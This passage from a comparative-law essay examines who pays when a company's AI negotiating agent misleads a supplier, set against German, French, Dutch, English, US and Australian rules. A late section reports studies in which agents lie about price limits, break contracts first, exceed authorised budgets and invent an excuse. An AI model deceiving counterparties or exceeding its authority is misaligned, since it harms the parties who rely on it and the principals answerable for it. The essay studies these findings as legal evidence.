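The section caps the compensation at what a valid declaration would have been worth to the other side. Suppose the pump maker's agent mistakenly places an order that would have earned the toolmaker €10,000, and the toolmaker turns down a €25,000 job to make room for it. The toolmaker loses €25,000 but recovers only €10,000, because the mistake should not leave it better off than a valid order would have. It recovers nothing if it knew about the mistake or should have noticed it. Under this rule, Giacomelli might have had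 to explain whether he noticed that the dealership's offer was exactly the balance of his loan.

Section 122 doesn't directly help the toolmaker in versions A and B, because "We will sign on Friday" announces a future contract and is probably not a binding declaration that the pump maker needs to cancel. If an agent accidentally places an order, its deployer must pay reliance loss even without fault, but if the agent accidentally announces that an order is coming, the deployer can avoid paying by proving that it was careful. This difference is a little strange, because the toolmaker may have spent the same money in both cases.

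A court could narrow the difference by analogy. The 1969 decision already compared the rule on late withdrawal to section 122, because in both a party disappoints an expectation that it created. Someone who deploys an AI agent also chooses software that can create false expectations, and saves money by doing so. No German court appears to have extended section 122 to an AI agent's assurances, and a judge might hesitate to do so because the Code normally requires fault for this kind of claim.

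Section 179 covers someone who makes a contract for another person without authority. If the supposed principal refuses to approve the contract, the other side can demand performance or damages from the unauthorized agent. An agent who didn't know they lacked authority owes only reliance loss, with the same cap as in section 122, and owes nothing if the other side should have known.

This rule would work well against the purchasing consultant from the earlier example, who runs an AI agent for the pump maker. If the software placed an order without the consultant having authority to place it, the toolmaker could try to recover its reliance loss from the consultant. The rule works badly when the pump maker runs the software itself, because there is no human agent to sue. Judges could apply section 179 by analogy and make the deployer pay what an honest but unauthorized human agent would have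 owed. They could also treat the software's order as the deployer's own mistaken declaration and use section 122. The amount would be much the same, but under section 122 the deployer must cancel in time.

### Can a company answer for its software's "fault"?

The fault requirement causes the most trouble in version A. If a human purchasing manager had carelessly told the toolmaker that the budget was approved, section 278 would make the pump maker liable for that carelessness as if it were the company's own, however well the company had trained and supervised the manager. But the section refers to the "fault" of "persons" whom a party uses to fulfill its obligations.

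On the traditional reading, software doesn't qualify because it isn't a person and can't be at fault. The pump maker would be liable only for human carelessness, such as choosing an unsuitable agent, writing poor instructions or failing to check its messages. This reading fits the wording and leaves the legislature to decide when someone should pay for an accident that no human could reasonably have prevented.

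Hacker takes the opposite view in *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*. He treats AI agents as hybrids between people and tools and supports applying section 278 to them by analogy, distinguishing between weak, medium and full autonomy. In *Die Rechtsfigur des Erfüllungsgehilfen im digitalen Zeitalter*, Lohmann and Preßler compare the debates in Germany and Switzerland and conclude that the legal concept of a helper still works when the range of helpers changes.

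The best argument for the analogy is that a company shouldn't be able to reduce its liability by replacing its purchasing manager with software. The toolmaker has the same expenses either way, while the pump maker saves a salary. A court also doesn't need to look for a guilty mind, because German law measures negligence by an objective standard. It could ask whether a careful human negotiator would have written "The budget is approved" after looking up the budget and seeing it marked "pending".

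That comparison is harder to make when software fails in ways that no human would. A careful purchasing manager would not invent a flood at the factory, so a judge who applied the human standard would find almost every invented fact negligent. The deployer would then in effect be liable without fault. Supporters of the analogy may welcome that result, but it goes further than their comparison with human helpers suggests.

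The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems, because the deployer has to prove that it took care under section 280(1) anyway. The court in Hamm thought that Aesthetify could easily have foreseen and prevented its chatbot's false claims about the doctors, and a court would probably say the same about an agent that invents budget approvals. Section 278 would decide the case only if the pump maker could show that it had tested and monitored its agent properly. The disagreement would hardly matter in version B, because human managers decided to withdraw. The court would need to attribute only the agent's words to the pump maker, not any fault in choosing them.

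*Legal Challenges Related to Contractual Negotiations via AI Technologies* finds no specific rules in Egypt or the United Arab Emirates on liability for AI errors in negotiations, so courts there must rely on general civil law. According to the paper, a claim requires an actual loss, an error by the AI and a causal link between them. Those conditions fit version A but not version B, in which the software made no error and its deployer changed its mind.

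### France, the Netherlands and Italy

French tort law covers financial loss caused by any fault, so French judges never needed to treat negotiations as a kind of contract. Article 1112 of the French Civil Code, in force since 2016, leaves parties free to start, conduct and break off negotiations, but requires them to do so in good faith. Withdrawal is therefore lawful in itself, and the claimant must point to something wrong in how the other side went about it. France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, decided in 1972 that the claimant doesn't have to prove that the other side intended harm. That helps a toolmaker whose customer's only mistake was to leave an AI agent unsupervised.

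The leading French case is the *Manoukian* decision of 2003. The clothing company Alain Manoukian had negotiated for months to buy the shares of another company, Stuck. The two sides had exchanged drafts, and Manoukian had accepted changes the shareholders wanted. On November 10, 1997, the shareholders promised the shares to a rival, Les Complices. They didn't tell Manoukian for 14 days and let it keep believing that only their accountant's absence was delaying the signature.

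The Cour de cassation agreed that the shareholders had acted in bad faith, but it limited what they owed to the costs of the negotiations and of Manoukian's preliminary studies. Manoukian also wanted compensation for the lost chance of earning profits from the business. The court refused because the shareholders had been free not to sell. Their fault was in how they withdrew, which hadn't caused that loss. Article 1112 now excludes compensation for the loss of the contract's expected benefits, and since 2018 it has also expressly excluded compensation for the lost chance of obtaining them.

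The argument is harder to accept in some cases than in others. Manoukian would still have lost the shares if the shareholders had told the truth on November 10. But a negotiator that conceals its plans until a rival seller has gone out of business may deprive the other side of an equivalent deal. The concealment causes that loss, although the lost contract is the one with the rival seller rather than the one under negotiation.

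Dutch law allowed far more in *Plas v Valburg* (1982). Plas, a building firm, submitted the lowest of the bids that the municipality of Valburg had invited for a swimming pool, but the council gave the work to a cheaper rival that bid late. The Dutch Supreme Court explained that negotiations can reach a point where both sides may trust that some contract will result. Breaking off can then itself be contrary to good faith, and the party that does so may even owe the other's lost profit. Earlier in the negotiations, a party may be free to leave but still have to pay some of the other side's expenses.

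Businesses came to regard Dutch negotiations as risky, and in *CBB v JPO* (2005) the court stressed that the test for liability is strict and calls for restraint. A party may break off negotiations unless doing so would be "unacceptable" because of the other party's justified trust that a contract would result, or because of other circumstances. Judges must consider how far the withdrawing party contributed to that trust, what legitimate interests it had, and whether something unforeseen had happened.

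The toolmaker's strongest point is that the pump maker contributed to the toolmaker's trust, since the agent announced the signing date and asked for work to begin. The pump maker would answer that it had a legitimate interest in not buying tools it no longer wanted. Under *CBB v JPO*, the toolmaker could lose that argument even though it might have won under the 1982 test.

Article 1337 of Italy's Civil Code has required parties to negotiate in good faith since 1942. Kessler and Fine describe it as one of two provisions that codified Jhering's doctrine. Under article 1338, a party that knew or should have known that a contract was invalid must compensate another party who innocently relied on it. Much like German courts, Italian courts generally ask whether the talks had advanced far enough to justify trust that a contract would follow, and whether the other side withdrew without a good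 reason. They usually award compensation for wasted expenses and opportunities lost elsewhere, but not for the profit from the failed deal.

### England's refusal

English law rejects a general duty to negotiate in good faith. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the Walfords offered Mr. and Mrs. Miles £2 million for their photographic processing business. The Mileses agreed to stop dealing with anyone else if the Walfords' bank confirmed the money was available. The bank confirmed it, but the Mileses sold to another buyer. The Walfords argued that the agreement to stop other talks included a duty to keep negotiating with them in good faith.

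In Walford v Miles, Lord Ackner, speaking for the House of Lords, called a duty to negotiate in good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". A negotiator may pursue its own interests, threaten to leave, and leave in the hope of getting better terms, as long as it doesn't make misrepresentations. He also thought the duty was unworkable, because the sellers, the Mileses, would not have known when they could stop negotiating, and a court could not have judged whether their reasons were good enough.

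The Walfords were left with £700 for expenses they had wasted because of a misrepresentation about the dealings with other buyers. Similarly, an English toolmaker could sue over the false statement about the budget in version A. In version B, the pump maker would have broken no duty by changing its mind, so the toolmaker could only claim for work it did at the pump maker's request.

Foreign experience seems to weaken the worry about workability. German courts have asked for decades whether a party had a valid reason to withdraw, and American courts enforce agreements to negotiate in good faith, as they did against Tribune and SIGA. Some of these decisions are hard to predict, but so are the results of many rules that English courts apply every day. In *Petromec v Petrobras* (2005), Lord Justice Longmore suggested that an English court should hesitate to disregard a duty to negotiate in good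 faith if the parties had deliberately written it into a binding contract.

The argument about adversaries holds up better. A duty of good faith that forbade hard bargaining would make negotiations pointless, and even the German rule leaves parties free to withdraw until they have made the contract look certain. English law also lets parties protect themselves. Lord Ackner accepted that a promise not to negotiate with others can be binding if it lasts for a definite time, which the Mileses' promise did not. In 1993 the Court of Appeal enforced such a promise that lasted two weeks. Von Hein notes that English lawyers give such precautions more weight than German lawyers do. The toolmaker could have asked for a signed promise to pay for its preparatory work, though it might reasonably reply that the agent's message was meant to make it start before anybody had time to draft one.

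AI agents weaken one part of Lord Ackner's reasoning, his doubt that a court could police a negotiator's motives, because a deployer's instructions to its agent are usually in writing. If the pump maker had told its agent, "Keep them interested, but we are buying from someone else," a judge could see its motive from that instruction. The instructions would be less useful as evidence if a deployer began sincerely and later changed its mind for several reasons at once.

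### When does a contract look certain?

The German test depends on how certain the contract seemed, and agents are very good at sounding certain. Kühne identifies several facts that have persuaded German judges: the parties had agreed on almost every term, one of them had begun to perform with the other's consent, one had done something that makes sense only if there is a contract, or one had encouraged the other to spend money. The message to the toolmaker encouraged spending, and its announcement of a signing date suggests that little remained to negotiate.

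Friendly messages alone shouldn't make it wrong to walk away. Suppose that over a month, the pump maker's agent sends 50 messages to each of 40 toolmakers, and most contain phrases such as "We love your proposal" or "This looks like a great fit." A toolmaker learns little more from all 50 than from one, because none settles a term or includes a request for work. Repeated calls from a human manager might show real interest because the manager's time is limited, but software can send encouragement to everyone.

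But the number of messages matters a great deal for the deployer. If one message in 500 wrongly announces a decision, the 2,000 messages will contain about four such announcements. The pump maker can't know which toolmakers will receive them, but it can predict that some will. This predictability fits the German rule against carelessly raising an unfounded hope better than the rule on withdrawal. It also gives the pump maker a reason to block certain phrases or have a human review them.

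The pump maker might instead add a disclaimer to every message saying that nothing is certain until both sides have signed. That would usually prevent a contract from looking certain. The disclaimer would be less convincing in a message that also said "Please start," because the toolmaker could argue that the pump maker had asked it to act as if the contract were certain.

Timing also affects the amount. In a 1989 case, a publisher that wanted to take over two magazines had paid an accountant and a lawyer before the seller broke off. Germany's Federal Court of Justice awarded only the expenses incurred after the conduct that made the contract appear certain, not everything the publisher had spent since the parties agreed on the main terms. That moment can be hard to identify when people negotiate. An agent's log may show it to the second, which helps the toolmaker prove its later costs and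 the pump maker exclude the earlier ones.

The German court's word "maintained" also matters for automated messages. Suppose the pump maker's managers cancel the project on Monday but nobody tells the agent, which keeps sending reminders about Friday's signing until Thursday. The pump maker has then maintained the toolmaker's expectation of a deal for three days after it lost its basis. The shareholders in *Manoukian* knew their excuse was false, whereas here perhaps nobody at the pump maker thought about the reminders. A French or German court could still find the pump maker at fault for failing to stop them. No court appears to have ruled on such a case.

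### Forty negotiations at once

Negotiating with several parties at once is generally lawful unless someone has promised exclusivity. A buyer that compares 40 toolmakers wants a contract with one of them and doesn't yet know which. The other 39 bear their own bidding costs, as losing bidders normally do.

However, Trans-Lex's *Principle of pre-contractual liability* (2016), like UNIDROIT's rules, treats it as bad faith to enter or continue negotiations while intending not to reach an agreement. The pump maker would break this rule if it had already chosen one toolmaker and told its agent to negotiate with the other 39 only to collect their prices. A company would rarely pay human buyers to conduct 39 sham negotiations. When software conducts them, almost all the cost falls on the toolmakers, which prepare drawings and estimates for a contract they can't win.

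The pump maker might also be liable in England, because *Walford v Miles* doesn't protect a negotiator that makes misrepresentations. If the agent told the toolmakers that the pump maker wanted to buy, it misstated the company's intention. The managers who gave the instruction knew the truth, so the toolmakers could even allege fraud.

A sincere buyer can also get into trouble by promising too much. Suppose the agent tells all 40 toolmakers, "We will sign on Friday. Please start," because it has learned that this gets better prices. The pump maker intends to buy from only one of them, so it will break at least 39 of these promises. If 39 disappointed toolmakers each spend €80,000, the total is €3.12 million. The pump maker's intention to buy from one of them would be a poor defense in Germany, because the agent assured each toolmaker that its own contract was coming.

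Bad faith is harder to find when the agent invents the tactic. Suppose a manager asks the agent to get the lowest possible price from one chosen toolmaker, and the agent opens talks with a rival only to get a quote it can use as a threat. The manager never meant to deceive the rival. Trans-Lex's rule refers to an intention, and a court could find one only in the software's plan. Under French law, the rival could argue that the manager was at fault for leaving the agent free to do this. In Germany, the claim would again depend on section 278 and the disputed question of whether software can be a helper. No court seems to have decided whether an agent's own strategy can count as its deployer's bad faith.

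*Les Complices*, the successful buyer in *Manoukian*, was not liable for buying the shares. The Cour de cassation held that merely contracting with someone who is negotiating with another party is not a fault, even if the buyer knows about the other talks, unless the buyer intends to cause harm or uses fraudulent tactics. The toolmaker that wins the pump maker's order therefore owes nothing to the 39 that lost. What the pump maker owes them may depend on how quickly it tells them its decision. A human buyer might be forgiven for taking a few days to call 39 companies, but an agent can write to all of them within a minute.

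## What would each legal system award on the same facts?

The toolmaker's claim could be worth from nothing to €280,000, depending on which country's law applies. The toolmaker gets nothing if the pump maker returns the prototype and every claim for money fails. If the pump maker keeps the prototype, it owes €12,000. A court that compensates the toolmaker for its wasted spending would award €80,000, or €105,000 if it also compensates for the lost job.

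A court that finds a contract, or treats the pump maker as if it had signed one, would award €280,000, which is the profit plus the money already spent. All these sums are before any deduction for salvage.

The table shows what the toolmaker could recover if its best claim succeeds, the ground for that claim, and the main obstacle. It assumes the court treats the agent's message as the pump maker's own and the pump maker keeps the prototype, so the toolmaker can still ask for €12,000 if its best claim fails. "Settled" means a court could reach the sum by applying established rules. "Arguable" means it would have to take sides on a disputed point of law or make a close judgment about the facts.

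| Legal system | Version A: nobody approved the budget | Version B: management changed its mind |
|---|---|---|
| United States | €80,000, or €105,000 with the lost job (arguable). Negligent misrepresentation or promissory estoppel; states differ on when negotiators owe each other care. | €80,000, or €105,000 with the lost job (arguable). Promissory estoppel; courts usually reject it if the parties have agreed on nothing. |
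| England | €105,000 (arguable). Negligent misstatement; the pump maker may have owed no duty of care. | €12,000 (settled), perhaps about €80,000 (arguable). Payment for requested work; the pump maker received only the prototype. |
| Australia | €105,000 (settled). Misleading conduct; a careless toolmaker may get less. | €80,000 to €280,000 (arguable). Estoppel or payment for requested work; the managers may not have known about the work. |
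| Germany | €105,000 (settled). *Culpa in contrahendo*; the pump maker escapes if it proves that it took care. | €105,000 (arguable). *Culpa in contrahendo*; the pump maker escapes if it had a good reason to withdraw. |
| France | €80,000 (settled), or €105,000 with the lost job (arguable). Fault in the negotiations; the fault must have caused each loss. | €12,000 to €80,000 (arguable). Fault in the manner of withdrawing; a change of mind is not itself a fault. |
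| Netherlands | €105,000, perhaps €280,000 (arguable). Misleading statement or unacceptable withdrawal; the test for withdrawal is strict. | €12,000 to €280,000 (arguable). Unacceptable withdrawal; the test is strict. |

The sums in version A are similar because all six systems can compensate a business that spends money relying on a careless false statement. The toolmaker's chances of getting the money vary much more, because Australian law doesn't require carelessness, German law makes the pump maker disprove it, and English law makes the toolmaker prove both carelessness and a duty of care. A claim for €105,000 is therefore worth much more in Sydney than in London. American courts rarely award damages for misrepresentation in failed negotiations, according to *From Freedom of Contract to Forcing Parties to Agreement* (Kottenhagen, 2006).

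### When management changes its mind

The systems differ on Version B because they disagree about whether withdrawing can itself be wrongful. In England it can't, so the toolmaker has to rely on the words "Please start." A claim for requested work is easiest when the other side benefited from it, as the owner did in *Lacey*, but half-finished tools are of no use to the pump maker. The toolmaker might do better with a collateral contract (a smaller agreement alongside the main one), another possibility Kottenhagen mentions. On this argument, the pump maker offered to pay for the early work and the toolmaker accepted by starting it. The pump maker would reply that its agent never mentioned paying for anything before Friday.

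An Australian judge was more generous in *Sabemo v North Sydney Municipal Council* (1977). The judge ordered the council to pay for a developer's extensive planning work on a civic center because the council had dropped the project for its own reasons, rather than because the two sides couldn't agree on terms. Those facts are very close to version B, although lawyers still argue about the legal basis of the decision. To get €280,000, the toolmaker would have to rely on *Waltons*, where the court awarded damages as if the retailer had signed the lease. But the toolmaker has only one message from an agent, whereas the Mahers had settled nearly everything with Waltons' solicitors.

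German and French courts can disagree even when both find the pump maker at fault. Suppose the toolmaker gets the message on Monday, immediately turns down the other job, and starts work. By the time management drops the project on Wednesday, the toolmaker has spent €50,000, including the cost of the prototype. Nobody tells it, so it spends another €30,000.

A German court that found no good reason for the withdrawal could award the full €105,000, because the contract had looked certain since Monday. Under French law, the pump maker did nothing wrong until Wednesday. Mazeaud (2006) explains in *Réparation des préjudices précontractuels* that, on a strict reading of recent decisions, a claimant can recover only the costs it would have avoided if the other side had withdrawn sooner. The toolmaker would get €42,000, made up of €30,000 for the later work and €12,000 for the prototype. If the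 pump maker had called on Wednesday, it might owe only the €12,000.

The toolmaker could cite a March 1972 decision in which France's Cour de cassation held a company liable for abruptly breaking off advanced talks without a legitimate reason, knowing that the other side had already spent heavily. The words "Please start" would help show that the pump maker knew of the toolmaker's spending. This is the toolmaker's best argument for recovering €80,000 in France, but the later decisions weaken it.

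The toolmaker has no realistic chance of recovering the €200,000 profit in France. In *Manoukian* (2003), the Cour de cassation upheld an award of only 400,000 francs, about €61,000. In a 2012 judgment published by Dalloz Étudiant, the court rejected an award of €10 million to Boyé, a company that had lost a serious chance of becoming a Sagem subcontractor.

The Netherlands has the widest range of possible awards. If the pump maker was free to withdraw without compensation, the toolmaker gets only the €12,000. If it was free to withdraw but had to pay expenses, as *Plas v Valburg* allows, the toolmaker gets at most €80,000. If withdrawing was unacceptable, the award could reach €280,000, though the toolmaker cannot count on that after *CBB v JPO*. A Dutch court can also order the parties to resume negotiating. Kottenhagen reports that English and German courts will not do this.

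In the United States, the toolmaker's clear message would improve its odds, but Schwartz and Scott's figures are discouraging for anyone who relied on talks that had produced no agreement. If the toolmaker won, the amount would still be uncertain. Kottenhagen says in one passage that promissory estoppel covers only reliance loss, and in another that it can also cover lost profit. American courts have taken both approaches. After a failed negotiation, the toolmaker could more realistically hope for €80,000 than €280,000, unless it can show a binding preliminary agreement.

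The toolmaker could recover the €280,000 more easily in Germany if the agent had sent a complete offer. German law makes an offer binding for a time unless the person making it excludes this, so the toolmaker could accept on Thursday even if the pump maker had tried to withdraw on Wednesday. Kottenhagen gives this as one reason failed negotiations cause less trouble in Germany.

### Does the lost job count?

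The €25,000 is harder to prove than the expenses, because the toolmaker has no invoices for work it didn't do. It has to show that the other customer made a real offer and that it turned the offer down because of the agent's message. Most of the six systems allow recovery of this kind of loss in principle once the pump maker is liable, but the legal authority for doing so is stronger in some than in others.

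The closest case is Australia's *Sellars v Adelaide Petroleum* (1994), in which a company dropped its talks with one partner because an executive at another had overstated his authority to commit his firm. The trial judge based damages for the lost opportunity on a 40 percent chance that the abandoned deal would have gone through, and the High Court upheld those damages. If the toolmaker's other job had been only 40 percent likely, it would count for €10,000 instead of €25,000, and the total would be €90,000.

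English law also compensates such losses, at least for fraud. In *East v Maurer* (1991), the buyers of a hair salon had relied on the seller's lie that he would stop working nearby. The Court of Appeal included £10,000 for the profit they could have made from a different salon. A toolmaker that proves only negligence would also have to show that the pump maker could have foreseen the loss, which shouldn't be difficult if the agent asked the toolmaker to start immediately. If the toolmaker could only claim payment for requested work, it would recover nothing for the lost job, because that claim covers only the value of the work it did.

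An American toolmaker could cite *Grouse v. Group Health Plan* (1981). In that case, a pharmacist accepted a job by phone, resigned from his old one and turned down another offer, but the new employer then hired somebody else. Minnesota's highest court based his damages on what he had lost by leaving the old job and declining the other offer. Other American courts need not follow it, and courts rarely award anything for a lost alternative in commercial cases.

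In Germany, a ruling by Munich's Higher Regional Court puts the claimant in the position it would be in without the breach of duty, according to a summary in Bavaria's legal database (Gesetze Bayern, 2024). The summary doesn't mention lost jobs, but without the breach the toolmaker would have taken the other job. The Civil Code also provides that compensation includes lost profit. The Dutch code also counts missed profits as financial loss, but a court that orders the pump maker to pay only expenses would leave out the €25,000.

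French courts have traditionally compensated the loss of a sufficiently certain chance of a contract with somebody else. Mazeaud argues that, after the Cour de cassation's decisions of 2003 and 2006, the claimant must show that it lost that chance because the other side was at fault in starting or prolonging the talks. The toolmaker can probably show this in version A, because the false statement led it to turn down the other job. In version B the statement was true when it was made, and the pump maker's later silence came too late to cause the loss. Mazeaud also quotes French scholars who find it paradoxical to compensate the lost chance of a contract with somebody else but not that of the contract under negotiation.

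### Which country's law applies?

If the pump maker and the toolmaker are in different countries, the court first has to decide which country's law applies. Courts in every EU country except Denmark use *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007), usually called Rome II. The United Kingdom kept Rome II's rules after leaving the EU. Article 12 covers claims that arise from dealings before a contract, including claims about the breakdown of negotiations. It applies even if the country whose law governs the claim has no doctrine of *culpa in contrahendo*.

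Article 12(1) applies the law that would have governed the contract "had it been entered into". It is worded as a rule, not as a presumption that a court can set aside because another country seems more closely connected. Under Rome I, a separate EU regulation on contracts, the seller's law normally governs a sale of goods if the parties haven't chosen another. The toolmaker is the seller in the example above, so a German toolmaker dealing with a French pump maker could claim €105,000 under German law, while a French toolmaker dealing with a German pump maker might get €42,000 under French law.

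Under Rome II, the chosen law determines who is liable, how far one party answers for another's acts and who has to prove what, as well as the sum awarded. A French court applying German law would therefore have to require the pump maker to prove that it took care, and might have to decide whether software can be a "helper" under section 278.

If the court can't determine which law would have governed the contract, the default under Article 12(2) is the law of the country where the damage occurred. The court can instead apply the law of the country where both parties have their habitual residence, or of a country with a manifestly closer connection to the case. A company's habitual residence is normally the location of its central administration, or of the branch involved in the dispute.

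The place of the damage can be hard to determine. If an Austrian toolmaker pays for materials from a bank account in Vienna and wastes them at its workshop in Slovakia, a court could choose either country. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2025) found few problems with the rules on failed negotiations, but noted that courts still struggle to locate purely financial losses under the general rule for torts, which uses the same test.

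AI agents make these questions harder because they can contact strangers in 30 countries in an afternoon. A human purchasing manager usually knows where a supplier is based and has some idea of the contract before asking it to start work. An agent may send the same message to a toolmaker, a design studio and another company's agent whose deployer it hasn't identified. Nobody may yet know who would be the seller, which branch would do the work or whose standard terms would apply. One law would normally govern each negotiation, but it could be a different law each time, so the pump maker could hardly predict how much a careless statement by its agent would cost.

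The parties can reduce this uncertainty by agreeing early on which law governs. Kottenhagen, who served as an honorary judge in Rotterdam for about seven years, recalls that a surprising number of signed international contracts didn't specify one. Article 14 of Rome II lets businesses choose the law for a claim before anything goes wrong, but only through a "freely negotiated" agreement. A choice-of-law line at the bottom of the agent's first message probably doesn't qualify if nobody discusses it. Two AI agents could negotiate the choice in seconds, but a court would then have to decide whether software can negotiate freely.

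A choice of law in the draft contract may also work, because it helps the court determine which law would have governed the finished deal. It is less helpful if the two sides sent standard terms that chose different countries' laws. A court outside Europe may not apply Rome II. American states have their own rules, and for misrepresentation many consider where the claimant received the statement and acted on it.

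### Attempts at a common rule

A shared rule would make the choice of law less important. Article 2.1.15 of the UNIDROIT Principles would probably give the toolmaker €105,000 in version A, which resembles the example of the bank branch that had no authority to sign.

Version B is less certain. Under the official comment, a party may reach a "point of no return" after which it can't withdraw abruptly and without justification. That point depends on how far its conduct gave the other side reason to rely on a deal and how many issues they had settled. In one example, a company assures someone of a franchise if they gain experience and invest $300,000. After they spend two years preparing, the company demands a much larger investment, and it has to pay their expenses. These facts are very similar to Hoffman's account of his dealings with Red Owl. The toolmaker also received an assurance and prepared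 for a contract, but it prepared for only a few days and may not have settled many terms.

The Principles generally exclude the €200,000 profit unless the parties expressly agreed to negotiate in good faith. *Agreements to negotiate in good faith* (Cohen, 2016) contains a draft comment that would let a claimant who proves expectation loss recover it in that case. The result would resemble the Delaware courts' award against SIGA.

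The *Draft Common Frame of Reference (DCFR)* (von Bar, Clive and Schulte-Nölke, 2009) offers model rules for European private law. Article II.-3:301 forbids breaking off negotiations contrary to good faith and makes a party that does so liable for "any loss caused to the other party by the breach". This wording covers the lost job if the breach caused it. It doesn't expressly exclude the lost profit, so a toolmaker could ask for €280,000. The pump maker would argue, as it would under French law, that its bad faith didn't cause that loss.

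The parties can't exclude or limit this duty by contract. A deployer could still have its agent send a disclaimer, because that affects what the other side can reasonably expect but leaves the duty in place. Under another article, a party acts contrary to good faith if it acts inconsistently with its earlier statements after the other party has reasonably relied on them to its detriment. This could help the toolmaker in version B.

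Neither the UNIDROIT Principles nor the DCFR is binding law. UNILEX, a database on the UNIDROIT Principles, calls them a "non-binding codification" that courts and arbitrators often refer to. According to UNILEX's *Preamble (Purpose of the Principles)*, they apply when the parties have agreed to them, and may apply when the parties have chosen no law. Such an agreement normally only makes the Principles part of the contract, and their Article 1.4 leaves mandatory national rules in force. The EU never adopted the DCFR as legislation, so a judge can use it only as a source of ideas.

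Arbitrators have more freedom than judges to apply such rules, but they can hear a dispute only if the parties have agreed to arbitration. That agreement would normally be in the contract that the pump maker was supposed to sign on Friday.

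## When is it reasonable to rely on what an AI agent says?

The toolmaker can win most of the claims described so far only if it had good reason to believe the pump maker's agent. American courts ask whether the claimant's reliance was justified, a German court may reduce the damages of a claimant that was careless with its own interests, and hardly any court will compensate someone who knew a statement was false. To apply these tests, a judge needs to know roughly how much a sensible business would trust the speaker. Judges know a lot about human buyers, but most of the evidence available to them about AI agents comes from experiments in simulated markets.

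### How dependable are negotiating agents?

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had the newest models in these experiments negotiate catering contracts. The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol, all from 2026. One agent played a customer and another a caterer, and they had up to 50 rounds to agree in ordinary language on prices, deliveries and payments. Every pairing ran three times in each of six versions of the market. In some versions costs were fixed, while in others prices jumped, ingredients spoiled and orders arrived short. Of the 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement, but about 15 percent of the contracts weren't worth signing for at least one side. Agents can reach a bad contract like this without either of them saying anything false.

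The second half of the experiment is more relevant to promises. The researchers wrote 180 contracts and had the models carry them out over 11 simulated weeks. The models played 4,860 games against programmed partners. Even when the partner was programmed to cooperate, the models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, and it typically withheld the final payment once all the food had arrived.

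The models' instructions were only to get the best result for themselves. When the researchers told them not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. A counterparty can't normally see an agent's instructions, so it can't tell which kind of agent it is dealing with. This matters most when the same agent makes the promise and controls the payment. In version B, human managers decided not to sign, so the agent's own tendency to break contracts was irrelevant.

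*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested whether AI agents make false statements when they bargain. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B) negotiated over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each agent had a price limit, and in some trials only one of the two agents also knew the other's. Another model graded how truthfully the better-informed agent had talked about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness. Every model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true.

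Courts would overlook much of the bluffing in a negotiation. The American Bar Association's conduct rules for lawyers don't ordinarily treat a statement about what someone will settle for as a statement of material fact, because everybody expects negotiators to bluff about it. In one exchange, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price". A false claim about what the goods had cost the seller would be more serious, because a cost, like a budget, is a matter of fact.

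Lie rates differ a great deal between models. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used cases from a business-school negotiation course, including job offers and a licensing deal. The lie rate was about 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 percent for GPT-5.2 and 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in single digits or the low teens for xAI's models. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that bidding agents, including GPT-5, had deception rates above 84 percent under instructions that didn't mention deception.

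Part of the difference comes from how researchers define a lie. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a simulated conflict announced what they would do next, and 44 percent of the announcements were judged dishonest even though the agents had no permission to lie. The researchers compared each announcement with the agent's next action. If an agent says "We will sign on Friday" and doesn't sign, that method can't show whether it never meant to sign or changed its mind. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses a definition much closer to the law of misrepresentation. Its grader compares every factual claim by a customer-service agent with the company's policy. An invented fee or approval step counts as false, but omitting information or steering the customer toward another option does not.

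The best evidence on unauthorized commitments comes from older models. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave buyer agents a budget and seller agents a wholesale cost, and told both to reject deals outside those limits. Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, bargained over cars, electronics and real estate. The researchers set some budgets below the seller's cost, so that the right decision was to walk away. OpenAI's o3 still went over budget in 2.7 percent of cases. The small model Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8 percent and sold below cost in 7.9 percent. The seller didn't know the buyer's budget, so it couldn't tell that the buyer's agent had exceeded its authority.

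Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is unusual because people traded real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell for them without approving any of the deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. In parallel runs, the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 sold a broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 sold it for $38. The lower price was only a poor bargain, but another exchange involved a false statement. An agent explained its slow reply by saying that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person online. Nobody spent money because of the statement.

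A judge could use this evidence against either side. If AI agents have a poor record, it is easier to show that the pump maker should have tested its own, but also harder for the toolmaker to explain why it trusted one. However, the pump maker chose the model, wrote the instructions and could have tested the agent many times before any supplier dealt with it, while the toolmaker had only the messages. Lie rates from simulated rice sales, for models the toolmaker may never have heard of, are weak evidence that its trust was unreasonable. The pump maker should have to point to something in this message or this deal that would have made a sensible toolmaker hesitate.

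### "AI can make mistakes"

The pump maker might point to a disclaimer. Many chat products display a line such as "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." The bank in *Hedley Byrne* avoided liability by giving its reference "without responsibility", so a deployer may hope a similar line will protect it.

The bank refused responsibility, however, while a line about mistakes only gives a warning. Even a clear refusal may not be enough in England, where the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a business use a notice to exclude liability for negligence that causes financial loss only if the exclusion is reasonable. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), surveyors valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and disclaimed responsibility to the buyer, who relied on the valuation anyway. The House of Lords held that the disclaimer was unreasonable. A court would have less sympathy for a toolmaker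 negotiating with another business than for a family buying a home, but the pump maker would still have to show that its notice was reasonable.

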